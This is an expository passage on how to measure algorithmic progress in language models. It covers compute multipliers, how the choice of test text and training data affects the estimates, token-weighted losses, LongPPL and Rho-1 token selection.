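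They did not control for context length. They roughly estimate that longer contexts lowered the loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. If the measured progress includes that effect, removing it would reduce a gain of 2.8 times a year to between 1.5 and 2.5 times. However, longer contexts became practical partly because of better algorithms, so it isn't clear that their effect should be removed.

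Another problem is that about 13% of the models had trained on the test text itself, so their losses partly reflect memorization. About 85% had trained on the training part of a test set but not on the test part, and about 2% had trained on neither. Keeping only the 85% left the median almost unchanged, at 5.7 months, but a new estimate should still avoid models that trained on the test text.

Gundlach and colleagues also cite a criticism of Ho and colleagues by Whitfill, who argues that models with more compute tended to have better algorithms too. Correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress over the whole period by about a factor of ten. Changing the test text would not solve the problem, because it comes from which models exist.

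### Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on C4

Gundlach and colleagues trained their own models, so they could keep the data, tokenizer and evaluation the same. They trained on C4 and evaluated on 500,000 tokens of validation text, using GPT-2's tokenizer and sequences of 128 tokens. This avoids most of the inconsistencies in Ho and colleagues' data, but every result is weighted by the token frequencies of general web text and measured with a short context.

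In the ablation experiments, they changed one part of a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss:

| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of encoding token positions | 1.44 |
| Newer normalisation, which keeps values in a stable range, applied before each layer and not after it | 1.87 |
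| Adam with weight decay in place of gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 |

Multiplying the separately measured gains from four of these changes (all but the optimiser) gives a factor of 3.55. Reversing the four together showed a combined gain of only 1.33 according to curves fitted across several model sizes, or 2.7 according to individual training runs.

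The common target in these tests was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. This is a perplexity of about 200, so the models were still at an early stage of learning English. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the loss on mathematics, code and explicit reasoning drops later in training than the loss on ordinary text. Reasoning therefore probably had almost no weight at this target, and an activation function that helped only with reasoning would look useless.

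### The growing gap between LSTMs and Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, with up to 29 million parameters. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the total loss to get the reducible loss. At a reducible loss of 3.4 (a total loss of 5.3), the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a reducible loss of 2.5 (a total loss of 4.4), it needed 29 times as much.

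This growth fits two power laws with different exponents, 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. At a reducible loss R, the ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute is proportional to R^−(1/0.067 − 1/0.093), or about R^−4.2. Lowering R from 3.4 to 2.5 therefore multiplies the ratio by about 3.6, which is nearly the full increase from 7.9 to 29.

This growth could be a scale effect, where the Transformer's advantage rises on each kind of token, or a weighting effect, where the average gives more weight to kinds on which the advantage was already large. The average alone isn't enough to determine which.

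The overall multiplier can't exceed the largest slice multiplier, so a pure weighting effect would require some kind of token on which the Transformer already had an advantage of at least 29 at the easier target. Losses by slice on the 500,000 validation tokens would show whether such a kind exists, but Gundlach and colleagues report only averages. Even those losses would probably miss much of the Transformer's advantage on distant information, because the sequences are only 128 tokens long. A similar experiment with longer sequences might find a larger gap at both targets.

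### From small experiments to 3,360 times

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. They estimate a total gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM. Up to rounding, this is the product of 352 from the change from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7 from Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe, and 2.6 from the remaining changes. The last factor includes a gain of 2, taken from other papers, for models that send each token through only part of the network.

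The total is extrapolated far beyond their experiments. Their largest Transformer took roughly 2 × 10^17 operations by the usual formula of 6 × N × D, so the 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger. Their fitted curve gives a loss of about 4.0 for that Transformer and about 2.7 at the 2023 budget. Models probably learn most of their mathematics and code between those losses, where the experiments had no runs. If the text's weights change within that range, the extrapolation can't reflect the change.

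Small errors in the exponents also have large effects. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 if they held the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million if they did not. The choice of floor mattered much less.

Ho and colleagues' rate, extended from 2014 to 2023, implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold, 6.5 times the 3,360-fold estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the remaining gap could come from better data, better tokenizers, errors in the exponents or many small innovations that they didn't test. Different test texts might also contribute, since one estimate uses news and encyclopedia articles and the other uses web pages. Neither study measured this effect, and the uncertainty in both totals is much larger than the gap between them.

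A growing multiplier also makes the yearly rate depend on the reference algorithm. For the same series of increasingly large Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues calculate a gain of about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and none relative to a standard Transformer. A rate of progress therefore needs a stated reference algorithm as well as a test text.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, begun in 2024, to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight specified chips. An entry must reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, the loss reached by an earlier reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model. The main contest limits models to about 124 million parameters, and a second track uses larger ones. Contestants publish their code and training records, so others can see what produced each gain.

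The contest fixes the data and the target, which makes it an unusually clean comparison. Record holders have cut the required compute by a factor of about 30. A 2026 analysis spreads this gain over the seven years since GPT-2 appeared in 2019, which gives a rate of about 1.6 times a year. Counting only the roughly two years of the contest would give more than five times a year. The lower rate assumes that the starting recipe, written in 2024, represents the methods of 2019.

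The LSTM comparison also implies a rate of about 1.6 times a year between 2012 and 2023, for models trained with about 10^18 operations. The agreement is partly luck, because the two estimates differ over the years they share. From 2019 to 2023, the LSTM study's experiments give a total gain of 2.85 times, while the speedrun rate gives 6.8 times. Some speedrun tricks may work only at that size, and the LSTM study may have missed some innovations. An estimate that also includes better training data is about 2.2 times a year.

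The contest rewards whatever lowers the average loss on web text fastest. An innovation that was worth 30 times the compute on reasoning but slowed training slightly on prose would probably lose. Contestants can also tune their settings to the exact target loss, and their results may not carry over to other text or other loss levels. The target corresponds to a perplexity of about 27, which is lower than in Gundlach and colleagues' measurements but still far above what large models achieve. The speedrun therefore measures progress in training small models on general prose well, but it is a poor measure of how algorithms affect the rarest and hardest tokens.

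The estimated yearly rates of 2.8, 2.1 (the rate behind the total of 3,360) and 1.6 come from different years, model sizes, data and reference algorithms as well as different test texts, so the differences between them don't measure how much the text matters. Isolating the effect of the text would require scoring the same trained models on all the texts.

### Choosing a text for a new estimate

The right test text depends on the question:

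| Question | Suitable test text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How fast have algorithms improved since the early 2010s? | WikiText, because many old models have scores on it | Only encyclopedia prose, with inconsistent vocabularies and contexts |
| Which of two training methods better predicts general text? | Held-out web pages | Common prose dominates the average |
| How fast are algorithms for programming improving? | Code from new or private projects | Much of the loss may come from arbitrary names and comments |
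| How fast are algorithms for mathematical reasoning improving? | Worked solutions, with the calculated steps as a separate slice | Few relevant tokens, and someone has to label them |

For most purposes, it is better to measure a separate compute multiplier on each of several domains, such as news, encyclopedia articles, web pages, code and mathematics, and publish them all. Paloma, a collection by Magnusson and colleagues, has text from hundreds of sources. The choice of weights hardly matters if the multipliers are similar, and if they differ, readers can see that the answer depends on the text. A researcher who needs a single number can combine the multipliers with the power mean and state the weights. Pooling the text first and reporting one average would instead weight each domain by its sample size.

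Researchers should also compare the models at a loss close to that of the systems in question. A multiplier measured at a loss of 5.3 is weak evidence about models with a loss near 2. Researchers who can run only small experiments can measure at several losses to see at least whether the multiplier is growing.

The test text must also be absent from both models' training data. Wikipedia and popular code repositories are poor choices for recent models, because most large training corpora include them. Text written after both models finished training is safer, and so is private text that has never been online. But if one model's data is much older than the other's, the older model will do worse on recent names and events in new text for reasons unrelated to its algorithm. Training both algorithms on the same corpus avoids this.

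For its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI measured loss on its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. It predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law to the losses of much smaller models trained with the same method. The prediction was accurate, although the small models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

That is good evidence that loss on a narrow kind of text can follow a smooth curve over a very wide range of compute. But OpenAI was predicting the result of one training method, and a compute multiplier compares two. Repeating the small runs with an older method would give a second curve, and the horizontal distance between the two would be a slice multiplier for code.

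## When the training data changes as well as the algorithm

A compute multiplier measures the effect of the algorithm alone only if both algorithms train on the same text. Developers change their training data about as often as their methods, and a better corpus can make a model more capable while raising its loss on ordinary text.

### Two corpora and one algorithm

Suppose that a lab trains two models with the same design and the same compute. One trains on general web pages, the other on textbooks and worked solutions. The results below are invented:

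| | Web model | Textbook model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on web pages | 2.50 | 2.62 |
| Loss on worked solutions | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Mathematics problems solved, out of 100 | 12 | 30 |

If the test text is 98% web pages and 2% worked solutions, the web model's average loss is 2.48 and the textbook model's is 2.59. Assuming loss floors of 1.9 for web pages and 0.8 for worked solutions, and an exponent b of 0.1, the textbook model looks as if it had trained with about a sixth of the web model's compute. A loss-based estimate would show a large setback, although the textbook model solves more than twice as many problems and the algorithm hasn't changed. On worked solutions alone, the same calculation gives the textbook model a compute multiplier of about 9. The two models would tie if worked solutions made up about 55% of the test text.

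A model can also have a low loss on a passage without being able to use the knowledge in it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of neural network design, describes models that were trained on a piece of knowledge in identical wording, in some cases 100 times, and still often couldn't use it to answer questions. They could when the training text restated the knowledge in varied forms. A model that has memorised a passage has a loss close to zero on it, so comparing losses on that passage would favour the less useful model.

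This is one reason to train on synthetic textbooks, which are explanations and exercises that another model wrote. Restating a fact in five ways helps a model answer questions about it but probably does little for predicting forum posts. The best-known example is Microsoft's Phi models, which are small and trained heavily on such text.

### The argument that most progress comes from data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", meaning whatever compute doesn't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that this label is misleading and that much of the remainder is better data. His main example compares Qwen3 with Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. He considers their architectures and training setups practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's corpus,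 which has large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages.

Millidge expects Llama 2 to be better at some things, such as recalling obscure forum posts from 2008 or predicting how a badly processed web page will continue. Those skills have little practical use, but they lower the loss on a general web scrape. If he is right, the weaker of the two models could have the lower loss on such a scrape, as in the invented example.

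He says he writes from experience and gives no detailed evidence. The Llama 2 comparison is also not controlled, because Qwen3 differs in the amount of its training text and in its later training, as well as in text quality. He proposed a suitable test, which is to train an old and a new recipe on an old and a new corpus with the same compute.

Steven Byrnes (2026) accepts much of this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Companies wouldn't spend billions of dollars a year on data from human experts if it didn't improve their models, but he writes that the improvement is probably in benchmarks and applications, not in perplexity. If so, better data would lower the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score but not the compute needed to reach a given loss. Byrnes also says that he is not an expert in training language models and that he wrote the essay quickly.

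Together, the two arguments imply that data may account for most progress on benchmarks and still contribute little to the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, since their rate comes from perplexity on news and encyclopedia articles. In that case the rate leaves out most data progress rather than counting it as algorithmic progress, which is slightly different from what Millidge's title claims.

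### Seven recipes and seven corpora

An experiment published in September 2026 comes close to the test that Millidge proposed. The researchers chose a public model recipe and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and include each year's changes to the architecture, optimiser and settings. The corpora run from OpenWebText, an imitation of the Reddit-linked pages that GPT-2 trained on, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web scrape. All runs used the same tokenizer and a context length of 2,048 tokens, with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations.

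The headline results measure tasks, because losses aren't comparable between models that trained on different corpora. Each model took OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. The researchers used held-out loss only to choose the best model size for each recipe, corpus and budget. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or corpus needed to reach the same benchmark score:

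| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier at 10^19 operations | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Newer corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

The figure of 15 is the yearly gain of 1.57 compounded over six years. It is far below 44, the product of the separate gains, and only a little above the gain from data alone. The researchers describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because the sum of a model effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores at one compute budget. But effects that add up in benchmark scores don't have to multiply in compute, because the compute needed to gain one more point changes along the curve. That analysis also used only one run for each of the 49 combinations.

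The result supports Millidge at small scale, but the researchers give several reasons for caution at larger scales. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from a corpus without junk, while a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. Many improvements to models also make larger runs possible, by keeping training stable or spreading it over more chips, rather than saving operations at a fixed size. Experiments with small models don't measure that benefit. A score on easy questions also weights some abilities more than others. The Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because its patents, legal opinions, papers and code do little for multiple-choice questions in plain English. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a benchmark of programming problems.

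### Whether validation loss can say anything about data

Gundlach and colleagues' paper entered this dispute when someone who shared Millidge's essay online misread the paper as support for it. That person later added a correction, and a commenter pointed out that the paper seemed to suggest the opposite. In the version available at the time, named algorithmic changes accounted for all but about a factor of three of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain over 11 years, so data could account for at most that factor. In the current version, the remaining factor is 6.5.

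The commenter then explained why this inference is unsafe. The experiments measured validation loss on a pretraining corpus, but the benefits of better data are especially likely to appear in task performance. The 22,000-fold figure is also based on loss, so data may have contributed little to it. Alex Fogelson, one of the paper's authors, replied that he and his co-authors don't claim that data makes up the gap or that their results explain broader improvements in capability. He thinks many specific changes have led to many specific differences in what models can do, and that these are hard to count in one unit.

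The paper supports the cautious reading. Gundlach and colleagues call perplexity a "dataset-relative benchmark". They trained every model on C4, so their results can't show the effect of changing the data. The gap of 6.5 doesn't measure that effect either, because small changes in their exponents would widen, close or reverse the gap.

Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates of the gains from better data in other work. *DataComp-LM* claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for its own new corpus, but found that most older web corpora were within a factor of three of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 operations. It supplies 240 trillion tokens of raw web text and standard training recipes. Participants filter the text as they like, train a model by a fixed recipe and score it on 53 downstream evaluations. Gundlach and colleagues regard a factor of up to three for data as too uncertain to include in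 their total. As in the 2026 experiment, these multipliers are based on task performance, so multiplying them by a loss-based gain mixes two different targets.

### FineWeb-Edu, HellaSwag and nanochat

Open reproductions of GPT-2 give another estimate of how much better data reduces the training needed. The analysis of the fixed-data NanoGPT speedrun also looked at models that Andrej Karpathy trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages that a classifier judged to be educational. It compared them with GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. GPT-2 was trained on about 100 billion tokens. Karpathy's reproduction of the largest version matched the original's score after fewer than 30 billion tokens, and his reproduction of the smallest did so after fewer than 10 billion. Including a data factor of about ten raises the total gain since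 2019 from about 30 times to about 300.

The analysis attributes much of that factor to how developers use data. GPT-2 probably went through its corpus about ten times, and a model learns less from each repeat, whereas Karpathy's copies trained on most of their text once. The smallest version of GPT-2 was also poorly sized for the amount of text it trained on. The analysis suggests that better text at a fixed corpus size gives a gain of only 2 to 4 times. The token counts for GPT-2 are estimates and could be wrong by a factor of three.

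The gain may also be specific to HellaSwag if FineWeb-Edu resembles that benchmark, though there is some evidence against this. *LLMs on the Line* reports the loss of several small models on the correct answers to benchmark questions. On HellaSwag, a model trained on C4 did slightly better than one trained on FineWeb-Edu, with a loss of 2.94 against 3.01. The FineWeb-Edu model's advantage was on MMLU, a collection of academic multiple-choice questions, where its loss was 2.14 against 5.04 for the C4 model. It seems right in general to worry that a corpus resembles its benchmark, but here the worry may apply to MMLU rather than HellaSwag.

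nanochat, Karpathy's later project, trains a small chat model from scratch. It matches GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 reasoning and knowledge tasks, for $73 of computing time, against an estimated $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests how this factor of about 600 might break down:

| Source | Suggested factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |
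| Better data | 8 |

Data is the largest item, but its size is a guess, and only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend. A change in nanochat's training data gives a cleaner figure. According to the nanochat leaderboard, a switch in March 2026 to ClimbMix, a filtered corpus from Nvidia, cut the training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. The CORE score fell from 0.2602 to 0.2571, a small drop compared with the variation between runs, which is about 0.0165 according to *pretraining priors d26 base*, the description of a model built with a modified copy of nanochat. The new corpus therefore gave about the same capability in 27% less time.

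The leaderboard also lists a validation loss, which fell from 0.746 to 0.719 bits per byte in the same step. This drop can't be converted into a compute multiplier, because nanochat seems to measure the loss on a held-out part of its own training corpus, so the test text changed along with the training text. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, a 3.7% drop on the same text would correspond to about 2.1 times as much compute, but here the lower loss may only mean that ClimbMix is more predictable than the previous corpus.

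### Predicting one loss from another

A developer who changes the corpus would like to know how a loss on the old text relates to a loss on the new one. To find out, Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 Transformers on six corpora, with 88 combinations of model size and training length for each. Some corpora consist of English web pages, StarCoder is all code, and ProofPile 2 contains a lot of mathematics. They paired models of the same size that had trained on the same number of tokens from different corpora, and fitted the relation

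L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ is the loss of a model trained and evaluated on the first corpus, and L₁ is the loss of its partner, trained and evaluated on the second. E₀ and E₁ are the floors of these losses. K sets the relative size of the two reducible losses, and κ sets whether they shrink at the same rate. Across all pairs of corpora, κ stayed between 0.88 and 1.13, while K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72. Different kinds of text thus have similar scaling exponents but very different amounts of reducible loss at the same compute.

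The relation can greatly reduce the training needed to fit a scaling law for a new corpus. Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted one from only eight small runs by translating the law they already had for another corpus. The translated law was almost as accurate as one fitted to all 88 runs, and explained at least 98.6% of the variation in loss for each corpus. A law fitted to the eight runs alone explained as little as 45%.

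A similar formula relates one model's losses on two different texts, but the shape of the curve depends heavily on the texts. For most pairs of web corpora, it is close to a straight line. For models trained on FineWeb, which has little code, further reductions in FineWeb loss brought smaller and smaller improvements on StarCoder. The StarCoder loss levelled off at a value that could be well above what training on code would reach. If it is, the change of corpus has no finite compute multiplier on code.

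On downstream tasks the curve usually bends the other way, with κ below 1. If κ is 0.5 and K is 1, a cut in reducible loss on web text from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers the task's reducible loss by 0.08, and a cut from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.13. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that these tasks correspond to a tail of the training text that models fit only when they are large or late in training. The curve's shape fits the argument that the last reductions in loss matter most, at least for multiple-choice questions. It also explains why loss on general text is a poor guide to loss on a task unless the curve connecting them is known.

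*LLMs on the Line* studies what determines that curve, using more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. The models include Transformers and Mamba, a recurrent state-space architecture, and vary in tokenizer, size, context length and optimiser settings. Changing the training corpus moved the curve a lot, while changing anything else moved it little or not at all.

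Suppose a new architecture reaches any given loss on C4 with half the compute, and its models lie on the same curve as the old ones when loss on a second text is plotted against loss on C4. Then an old and a new model with equal loss on C4 also have equal loss on the second text. The compute multiplier is therefore 2 on both texts, and it doesn't depend on how the tokens are weighted.

But the agreement is between losses averaged over whole corpora, and it is looser than it looks in a graph. A Transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 420 million parameters, trained on about 8 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and reached the same loss of 2.90 on that corpus. On the Pile, the Transformer's loss was 3.89 and Mamba's was 4.02, a difference that corresponds to nearly twice the compute on Kaplan and colleagues' curve. On the correct answers to questions from five benchmarks, Mamba had the lower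 loss on all five, averaging 3.88 against 4.04. Models on a shared curve could also have token-level differences, like those Li and Merrill found between hybrids and Transformers, if the differences cancel out over a whole corpus.

### Separating the algorithm from the data

Changing the corpus in the same table changes far more than changing the architecture. These are the losses of three Mamba models of the same size, each trained on about 8 billion tokens:

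| Test text | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on the Pile | Trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.32 | 3.31 |
| The Pile | 4.02 | 2.75 | 4.13 |
| C4 | 3.66 | 3.70 | 3.17 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.77 | 3.76 | 3.85 |
| SlimPajama | 3.78 | 3.50 | 3.61 |
| Average of the five texts | 3.63 | 3.41 | 3.61 |
| Average of five benchmarks (loss on correct answers) | 3.88 | 4.70 | 4.75 |

Each model wins on its own corpus by a wide margin. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu has the worst average loss on text and by far the best on benchmarks, much like the textbook model in the invented example. (All three were weak models, and their benchmark figures are losses, so the table doesn't show how many questions they got right.)

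An estimate of algorithmic progress therefore has to keep the corpus fixed. *Physics of Language Models* does this in its test of Canon layers, a small addition to a network's architecture, by training all 64 models on the same high-quality web corpus. In Nvidia's runs with equal budgets, models trained on that corpus averaged 60.1 across ten tasks, compared with 57.0 for the *DataComp-LM* corpus and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu. This seven-point spread is larger than the gain from Canon layers, so a comparison across corpora could have hidden the gain or made it look twice as large.

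For a researcher who has an old and a new recipe and an old and a new corpus, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train both recipes on the old corpus at several levels of compute, with the learning rate tuned for each recipe. If the budget allows, repeat this on the new corpus. Each corpus gives one compute multiplier for the algorithm.
2. Measure loss on several texts that come from neither corpus, in bits per byte if the tokenizers differ. Never use a held-out part of one of the corpora to compare models trained on different ones.
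3. Measure the effect of the data by keeping the recipe fixed and comparing the corpora on tasks, and name the tasks beside the result.
4. Report the algorithm's multiplier, the data's multiplier and the joint gain as three separate numbers. The joint gain has to come from its own comparison, since the product of the other two can be far too high, as it was in the 2026 experiment (44 against about 15).

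The texts in step 2 need careful selection. RefinedWeb and SlimPajama are nominally outside corpora, but SlimPajama includes a cleaned copy of C4, which probably helps the model trained on C4. Most large corpora also draw on the same web scrape, so evaluators have to remove shared pages from the test text first.

Adding a data-quality term to the scaling law is a simpler way to adjust for some changes in training data. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) adds such a term to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and tests it by corrupting training text with measured amounts of noise. The loss followed the extended law predictably, even on runs not used for fitting. A single number can describe quality in this case because noise makes text worse for every purpose. Textbooks, however, are better than forum posts for learning algebra and worse for learning how people write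 on forums, so their quality would need a different value for each test text.

A comparison has failed if the ranking of models reverses when the test text changes. In the table, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a lower loss than the model trained on C4 when tested on RefinedWeb (3.77 against 3.85), but a higher loss when tested on SlimPajama (3.78 against 3.61). Both gaps are several times the usual variation between random seeds. A reversal means that the multiplier is above 1 on one text and below 1 on another, so the weights determine whether the average shows progress or a setback. In the invented example, the average would show a setback with 54% worked solutions and progress with 56%.

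Loss and task performance can rank two training recipes differently even when the data is the same. In the 2026 experiment, the GPT-NeoX recipe had a lower held-out loss on FineWeb-Edu than the GPT-2 recipe but a lower benchmark score at the largest budget. The researchers suspect noise in the benchmark, and more runs would settle whether that is the cause.

Before calculating a multiplier, researchers can look for reversals by plotting each model's loss on one text against its loss on another. If the old and new models lie on a single curve, one multiplier describes both texts fairly well. Separate curves suggest that the training data has changed. Many developers no longer describe their corpora, so for recent commercial models this plot may be the only evidence of such a change. Making it requires access to the probabilities that the models give to each token.

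## Reweighting the loss towards rare and difficult text

Training both algorithms on the same corpus removes differences in data from the comparison, but token frequency still sets the weights in the loss. To make rare or difficult text count for more, a researcher has to choose other weights, and each choice relies on its own assumptions.

### Four ways to change the weights

The simplest option is to publish a loss and a compute multiplier for each slice, without averaging them. This assumes only that the slices are sensible and large enough to measure. Readers who need one number then have to pick their own weights.

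Averaging over domains with equal weight is almost as simple, but the result depends on how the domains are divided. Splitting "code" into Python and Java, for example, doubles the weight of code relative to the other domains. Equal weights on the losses also don't give equal weights in the compute multiplier, because a domain counts there in proportion to its reducible loss. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments, the reducible losses of two corpora differed by a factor of up to about 1.8 at the same compute. Two such domains would have weights of roughly 64% and 36%. Setting equal weights in the power mean of the slice multipliers avoids this imbalance.

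A third option is to weight each prediction by its context. For example, a token might count ten times as much if it follows an equals sign in a worked solution. This requires recognizing from the earlier text alone that an important step comes next, which is easy after "37 × 24 =" but much harder in the middle of a proof.

The most elaborate option is to weight each token by its own type or difficulty, so that rare or badly predicted words count for more. This assumes that rare or difficult tokens are more valuable, which is doubtful, since reasoning often depends on common words and many hard tokens are names nobody could guess. Weighting by token also has a technical flaw that weighting by context avoids.

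### Why the weight shouldn't depend on the token that occurred

Take a single context, and let p_j be the true probability that token j comes next and q_j the probability that a model gives it. The expected loss is −Σ p_j ln q_j. Because ln x is never more than x − 1,

Σ p_j ln(q_j / p_j) ≤ Σ p_j (q_j / p_j − 1) ≤ 0

with equality only when q equals p. The expected loss is therefore lowest for a model that gives the true probabilities, and no other model can beat it.

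Now multiply the loss on token j by a weight w_j. The expected weighted loss is −Σ w_j p_j ln q_j. Let Z = Σ w_j p_j and r_j = w_j p_j / Z, so that the r_j add up to 1. Then

−Σ w_j p_j ln q_j = Z × (−Σ r_j ln q_j)

This is a constant times the ordinary loss on a text whose true probabilities are r, so the minimum lies at q = r:

q_j = w_j p_j / Σ w_i p_i

The best model under the weighted loss gives the true probabilities only if every token that can occur has the same weight. Suppose that there are two possible tokens, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and that the rare one has nine times the weight:

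| Model's probabilities | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (true) | 0.33 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.25 |

The weighted loss is lower for the model that gives two outcomes equal probability when one is nine times as likely as the other. Pinto and colleagues' token-balanced loss, which gives every token type equal weight, has the same property. In a context with no information about the next word, the prediction that minimizes this loss gives "the" and "polyphonic" the same probability.

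A weight that depends only on the context is the same for every possible next token. It multiplies −Σ p_j ln q_j for that context by a constant, so the minimum stays at q = p. A researcher can therefore give mathematics documents or late positions any weight without rewarding false probabilities.

The flaw also affects slices defined by token type, because a slice gives tokens inside it a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. A model could reach a very low loss on rare words by predicting rare words everywhere. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, but a new model may still look better on rare words partly because it has moved some probability towards them in general. That shift would raise the loss on common words, so researchers should publish both losses. They can also test for the shift by adding a constant to the old model's scores for all rare types. If this alone reproduces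 the new model's losses on both slices, the new model hasn't learned anything more about when rare words occur.

The same rule applies to labels, which are safer to assign using only the text before each position. An annotator who marks "calculated" tokens in a finished solution has seen the tokens, and may mark a position only because a number appeared there. Likewise, a third model's entropy is a safe measure of difficulty because it depends only on the context, unlike the model's loss on the token that occurred.

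### LongPPL and distant context

Some methods use a reference model to choose which tokens count. One is LongPPL, a long-context perplexity measure that Fang, Wang and colleagues proposed in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024). They argue that ordinary perplexity is a poor measure of how well models handle long documents because it averages over all tokens. Most tokens can be predicted from the last few sentences, so the average hides how well the model predicts the few that depend on much earlier text.

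LongPPL has four steps:

1. Run a reference model over a long document and record the log probability of each token given all the text before it.
2. Run it again with the context cut to roughly the last 4,096 tokens.
3. Keep a token if the full context raises its log probability by more than 2, and if its log probability with the full context is above −2. The token must therefore become at least 7.4 times as likely, and end up with a probability of at least 13.5%.
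4. Calculate the perplexity of the model under test on the kept tokens only.

The 13.5% threshold removes tokens that stay hard to predict even with the whole document. Fang and colleagues tested the rule on LongEval, a benchmark where a model retrieves a value from a long list and the answer tokens are known. Using only the gain from context, they separated answer tokens from other tokens with 85.6% accuracy, and adding the threshold raised this to 98.2%.

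They then calculated LongPPL on 50 long government reports and compared it with scores on three long-context benchmarks. A strongly negative correlation is good, since lower perplexity should go with higher scores:

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| LongPPL with graded weights | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

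This is some of the best evidence that reweighting the loss can make perplexity a useful guide to a particular ability. But the detailed results cover only nine models, and other thresholds gave correlations between −0.75 and −0.96.

The choice of reference model can also change which model has the better LongPPL. Mistral-7B did better than Qwen2-7B with Qwen2-72B as the reference (2.48 against 2.66), but worse with Mistral Large 2 (3.10 against 2.48), so neither reference gave the better score to its own developer's small model. A model can't serve as its own reference either, because LongPPL no longer distinguished good long-context models from bad ones when Fang and colleagues tried this.

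LongPPL's weights depend on the token that occurred, so the proof applies to it. It never counts a token to which the reference model gave a low probability, so a model can give such tokens zero probability without worsening its LongPPL score. This probably does little harm when models were trained with the ordinary loss and never tuned on LongPPL, but it would matter if developers started optimizing for LongPPL.

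LongPPL doesn't necessarily help with other abilities. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which compares ways of writing out reasoning, two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The reasoning texts were short, so there was little distant context to use. There is also some doubt that only a few tokens benefit from distant text. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that over 40% of tokens became easier to predict in almost all settings when the context doubled in length. Fang and colleagues found that under 10% of tokens in the government reports gained more than 2 in log probability. Both results can be right if many tokens gain a little and a few gain a lot, but an index that counts only the tokens with large gains leaves out the rest of the improvement.

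### Rho-1 and training on selected tokens

Rho-1 uses a reference model to change the training, not the measurement. Its starting point was an experiment by Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*. They continued the training of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages, and tracked the loss on about 320,000 validation tokens. They sorted the tokens into four classes:

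| Loss during training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| Falling from high to low | 26% |
| Rising from low to high | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

Only about a quarter of the tokens showed a clear improvement. Many of the tokens whose loss kept fluctuating turned out to be noise. Lin and colleagues concluded that a model wastes effort on text it already predicts well and on text it can't learn, and designed a method to skip both:

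1. Train a reference model on a small, high-quality dataset. For mathematics they used 0.5 billion tokens, partly written by GPT models and partly curated by people.
2. Run the reference model over the large corpus and record its loss on every token.
3. During training, subtract the reference model's loss on each token from the loss of the model in training. The difference is the excess loss.
4. Rank the tokens in each batch by excess loss and update the model only on the top 60% (70% for a larger model). The model still reads the other tokens as context.

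A high excess loss means that the reference model can predict the token but the model in training can't yet, so the token is probably learnable. A typing error has a high loss under both models, so its excess loss is low. A token drops out of the selection once the model predicts it about as well as the reference does.

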